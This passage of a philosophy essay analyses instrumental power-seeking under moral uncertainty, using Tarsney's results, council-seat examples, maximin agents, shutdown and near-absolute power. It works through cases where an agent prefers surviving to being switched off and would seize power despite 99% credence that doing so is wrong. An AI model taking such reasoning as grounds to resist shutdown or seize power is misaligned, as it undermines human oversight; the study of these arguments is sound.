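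The proof of Proposition 2 starts with the best lottery in the old region. The new region extends beyond that lottery in every direction, so the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is an improvement unless the agent thinks all outcomes are equally good.

Relabelling weakens these results. Suppose one position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second position offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the second position includes the first and adds a lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the first position, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either. This is why permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. Permuted interiority gives a stronger result because an agent indifferent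 between the old set and its relabelled copy still strictly prefers the larger set around the copy. Agents with nearly the same utilities do too, which makes a random agent more likely to choose the larger set.

### From one utility function to several moral theories

The two relations without relabelling depend on facts about each utility function taken separately. If one position includes another, no utility function ranks the first lower. This makes the relations useful for moral uncertainty, although no publication appears to have drawn the consequence, which follows in two steps.

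1. Suppose each moral theory scores the final outcomes on a fixed common scale and ranks lotteries by their expected score. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then means maximising a single utility function, the credence-weighted sum of their scores, as it did with reward functions.
2. The best of the old lotteries is still available in the new position. The best lottery there is therefore at least as good.

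An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness thus never prefers its old position to one that keeps every old option and adds more. If the new position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent strictly prefers it, unless the agent's theories cancel out exactly, so that every outcome has the same average score.

In the council example, the average scores are 0.6 for the clinic and 0.5 each for the hospital and the wood. Without a seat, the agent expects a score of about 0.533. With a seat, it raises the chance of the clinic and expects 0.54. The gain is a tenth of the gap between the best average score and the mean of the three. If the clinic scored 0.5 on both theories, the gap would be zero and the seat would be worthless to an agent that can't learn.

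This argument doesn't require the agent to treat hospitals and woods as interchangeable, or to learn anything about morality. But learning increases the gain. An agent that will know the true theory before it votes expects 0.58, and cancellation can't affect it, because it acts on one theory at a time and gains from the seat under any theory that ranks some outcomes above others.

The woodland agent that sold its land is not a counterexample, because keeping the land meant losing the sale. The trustee who expected a developer to sway them is not one either, because Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change, and the trustee was not certain of that.

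The first step also assumes that every theory evaluates risk by expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this assumption "a little awkward", because some theories handle risk differently, for example by judging a gamble by its worst result. They add that their bargaining approach and maximising expected choiceworthiness share this limitation. Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, show that there are several ways to maximise expected value when an agent is unsure about both facts and values, and that these lead to different decisions unless a certain condition holds.

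### Why a worst-case rule breaks the argument

If an agent instead uses maximin across theories, it chooses the lottery whose lowest expected score on any theory is highest. Its credences then make no difference, as long as none of them is zero.

A maximin agent, which judges an option by its lowest score on any theory, may have no use for more power. Suppose there are three theories, each of which gives 1 to a different outcome and 0 to the other two. An equal lottery between the three outcomes scores 1/3 on every theory, and any other lottery scores less than that on at least one. If the equal lottery is already the default, a maximin agent gains nothing from a seat on the council, or even from complete control of it. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the theories, would raise its expected score from 0.333 to 0.35 by taking the seat.

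A maximin agent may even accept a loss to avoid a free option. Suppose a coin toss will decide between the hospital, which scores 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, and the wood, which scores the reverse. Before the toss, both theories give this arrangement an expected score of 0.5. Now someone offers the agent the right to cancel the result after the toss and build a very small clinic instead, which scores 0.4 on both theories. Whichever project the coin picks, its worst score is 0, so the agent will cancel it and build the clinic. If the agent foresees this, it does better to refuse the offer and keep the expected score of 0.5.

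A resolute chooser could accept the new option and never use it, but a sophisticated chooser can't rely on its later self to leave it unused. This problem arises only in sequences of decisions, which, as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, philosophers' proposals about moral uncertainty typically don't consider.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, analyse the same conflict for an agent with a set of probability distributions instead of a set of theories. The agent must guess whether a hidden number is 0 or 1. It knows that 1 has probability 2/3, and it will first see a signal whose connection with the number is completely unknown. The plan with the best worst case is to guess 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. But after seeing the signal, the agent can't rule out any probability that the number is 1, so it prefers to guess at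 random, and it knows in advance that it will. With a single probability distribution, the conflict can't arise. According to *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent that applies the worst-case rule afresh after each observation would pay not to receive information.

Grünwald and Halpern also give a condition that guarantees consistency. The agent's set must contain every combination of what its members imply about the signal and what they imply about the number once the signal is known. In the coin example, the agent would have to take seriously the possibility that theory 1 is right if the coin lands heads and theory 2 if it lands tails, and the reverse, but hardly anyone believes that a coin toss could settle which moral theory is true.

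### Is the result trivial?

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its value a tautology, since nobody can be worse off for having an ability with no drawbacks. The first of Tarsney's two replies is that an agent that strictly prefers a position will also run some risk to get it. Suppose that trying for the council seat may start a scandal that leaves the woodland derelict, an outcome that scores 0 on both theories. The agent that can't learn which theory is right should try if the chance of a scandal is below about 1.2%, while an agent that will learn should try if the chance is below about 8%.

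Tarsney's second reply is that the simple relations cover several familiar instrumental goals. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns (a point closely related to Good's theorem). General-purpose resources such as money or computing power may give an agent more options of every kind. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could presumably bring about the same lottery by doing nothing.

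If that is right, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness never loses by surviving, however it divides its credence. But the argument works only if doing nothing has exactly the same result as being switched off. An idle machine still uses electricity, and its owners may have to guard it or put off buying a replacement. In the eight-state fork, Off has its own reward that no surviving agent can collect, so surviving doesn't keep the shutdown outcome available, which is why Turner and colleagues needed symmetry. The two options also differ if any of the agent's theories assigns value to the act of accepting shutdown.

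Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options ranked by inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off some possibilities. Buying computing power, for example, uses money that could have gone to famine relief. Even a small loss can change the agent's choice. If taking the council seat lowered every score by 0.01, an agent that can't learn would turn it down, because the seat would otherwise gain it less than 0.007. An agent that will learn the true theory would still accept, because it would otherwise gain about 0.047. When new options come with a loss, the assumption about learning can therefore again affect whether the agent takes them.

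Taking power from others also closes off possibilities. Thorstad's bank robber gains whatever the money can buy but loses every future in which nobody robbed the bank. If those futures matter on some of the agent's moral theories, inclusion doesn't hold, and the agent has to weigh the gains against the losses.

### Two positions that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that when each of two positions has something the other lacks, no measure of how much power each one gives can work for every random agent. Suppose the council has four proposals for a valley: a clinic, a school, a wetland and a quarry. In one position, the agent can strike out any one proposal, and the council draws lots among the other three. In the other, the agent can raise the chance of any one proposal to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

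Neither position offers all the options of the other, even after relabelling. Striking out a proposal cannot give any proposal more than a 1/3 chance, and raising one cannot leave any proposal with less than a 1/6 chance. Which position is better depends on what the agent cares about.

| Theory | Strike one out | Raise one to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is terrible (0), the rest are fine (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
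| One outcome is prized (1), the rest are worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If an agent's utilities are almost certain to follow the first pattern, it will almost certainly want to strike one out, and if they are almost certain to follow the second, it will almost certainly want to raise one. Either can be true even if we have no idea which outcome is the terrible or prized one. Any complete ranking of positions therefore gives the wrong prediction for some random agents.

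One natural measure Tarsney mentions is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. The two positions tie at about 0.65 on this measure, yet either one can be almost certain to be chosen, depending on the distribution. POWER has the same problem, since its rankings also depend on the distribution.

For a morally uncertain agent, its credences take the place of the distribution. Suppose it has credence c in a theory of the first kind and 1 − c in a theory of the second kind, and will learn which is true before it uses its position. The two positions are worth

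strike one out: c + (1 − c)/3,

raise one: 5c/6 + (1 − c)/2.

Striking out an option is better when c is above 1/2. An agent that mostly believes morality is about avoiding disaster wants a veto, while one that mostly believes it is about achieving some great good wants a way to promote that good. Which power the agent seeks depends on its confidence in each kind of theory, so an onlooker can't predict it from the structure of the two positions.

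The turning point is also 1/2 for an agent that never learns, if it has only these two theories and knows which proposal each one singles out. But the turning point depends on the scale. If the prized outcome is worth 3 instead of 1, the veto is better only when c exceeds 3/4.

### Near-absolute power

The ranking problem is less serious when one of the positions offers enormous power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With three outcomes, absolute power covers the whole triangle, so it includes every other position. Tarsney regards it as an idealisation. But the value of a position changes only gradually as its lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

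Suppose a third position lets the agent give any one of the four proposals a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. This is worth 0.99 on the theory that one outcome is terrible and 0.97 on the theory that one outcome is especially good. On both theories, it is better than the power to raise one proposal's probability to 1/2. Only the veto can remove a proposal completely, but an agent that will learn the true theory prefers the veto only if its credence in the first theory is above about 98.5%. An onlooker therefore no longer needs to know the agent's credences to predict its choice, unless the agent is nearly certain of the first theory.

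How much the agent would risk for such power depends on what it already has and how bad failure would be. With even credences, the power to raise one proposal is worth about 0.67 and near-absolute power is worth 0.98. If the agent starts at 0.67 and a failed attempt scores 0, it should seek near-absolute power even with a 30% chance of failure. If its present position were already worth 0.95, it should accept only about a 3% chance. The limit is also about 3% if it starts at 0.67 but failure would be a disaster scoring −10 on both theories. Tarsney makes the same two exceptions, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

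Moral uncertainty can make an agent willing to accept a greater loss to gain power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a small credence in a theory with extreme stakes can determine what an agent chooses. Suppose an agent has a total credence of 0.99 in theories on which seizing near-absolute power loses 1 unit of value and brings no benefit. On the remaining theory, only one of the four outcomes matters, and it is worth V. Seizing power raises the chance of that outcome from 1/2 to 0.97, an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.47 × V, which outweighs the expected loss once V exceeds about 211. The agent would then seize power although it is 99% confident that doing so is wrong. A limit on V would prevent this, but the encyclopedia notes that bounded scales have odd consequences too, such as extreme caution when things are already going well.

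Thorstad observes that most people find world domination rather unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. This seems to conflict with Tarsney's claim that no expected utility maximiser prefers any other position to absolute power. The disagreement depends on whether outcomes include the past, as they do in Gallow's grand-world decisions. A ruler can bring about a free society by stepping down, but not a history in which people governed themselves throughout. On some moral theories that history is the best one, and an agent with enough credence in them has a reason to refuse absolute power. Tarsney allows that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail.

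One agent can also have near-absolute power without others having less. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

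Tarsney contrasts an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power with an agent in a world of many competing agents, much like the present human world. In that world, even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Trying to gain more power is usually risky and rules out some attractive futures, such as a quiet private life. Most of the second agent's choices are like the one between the veto and the power to promote a proposal, and what it does depends on which moral theories it believes.
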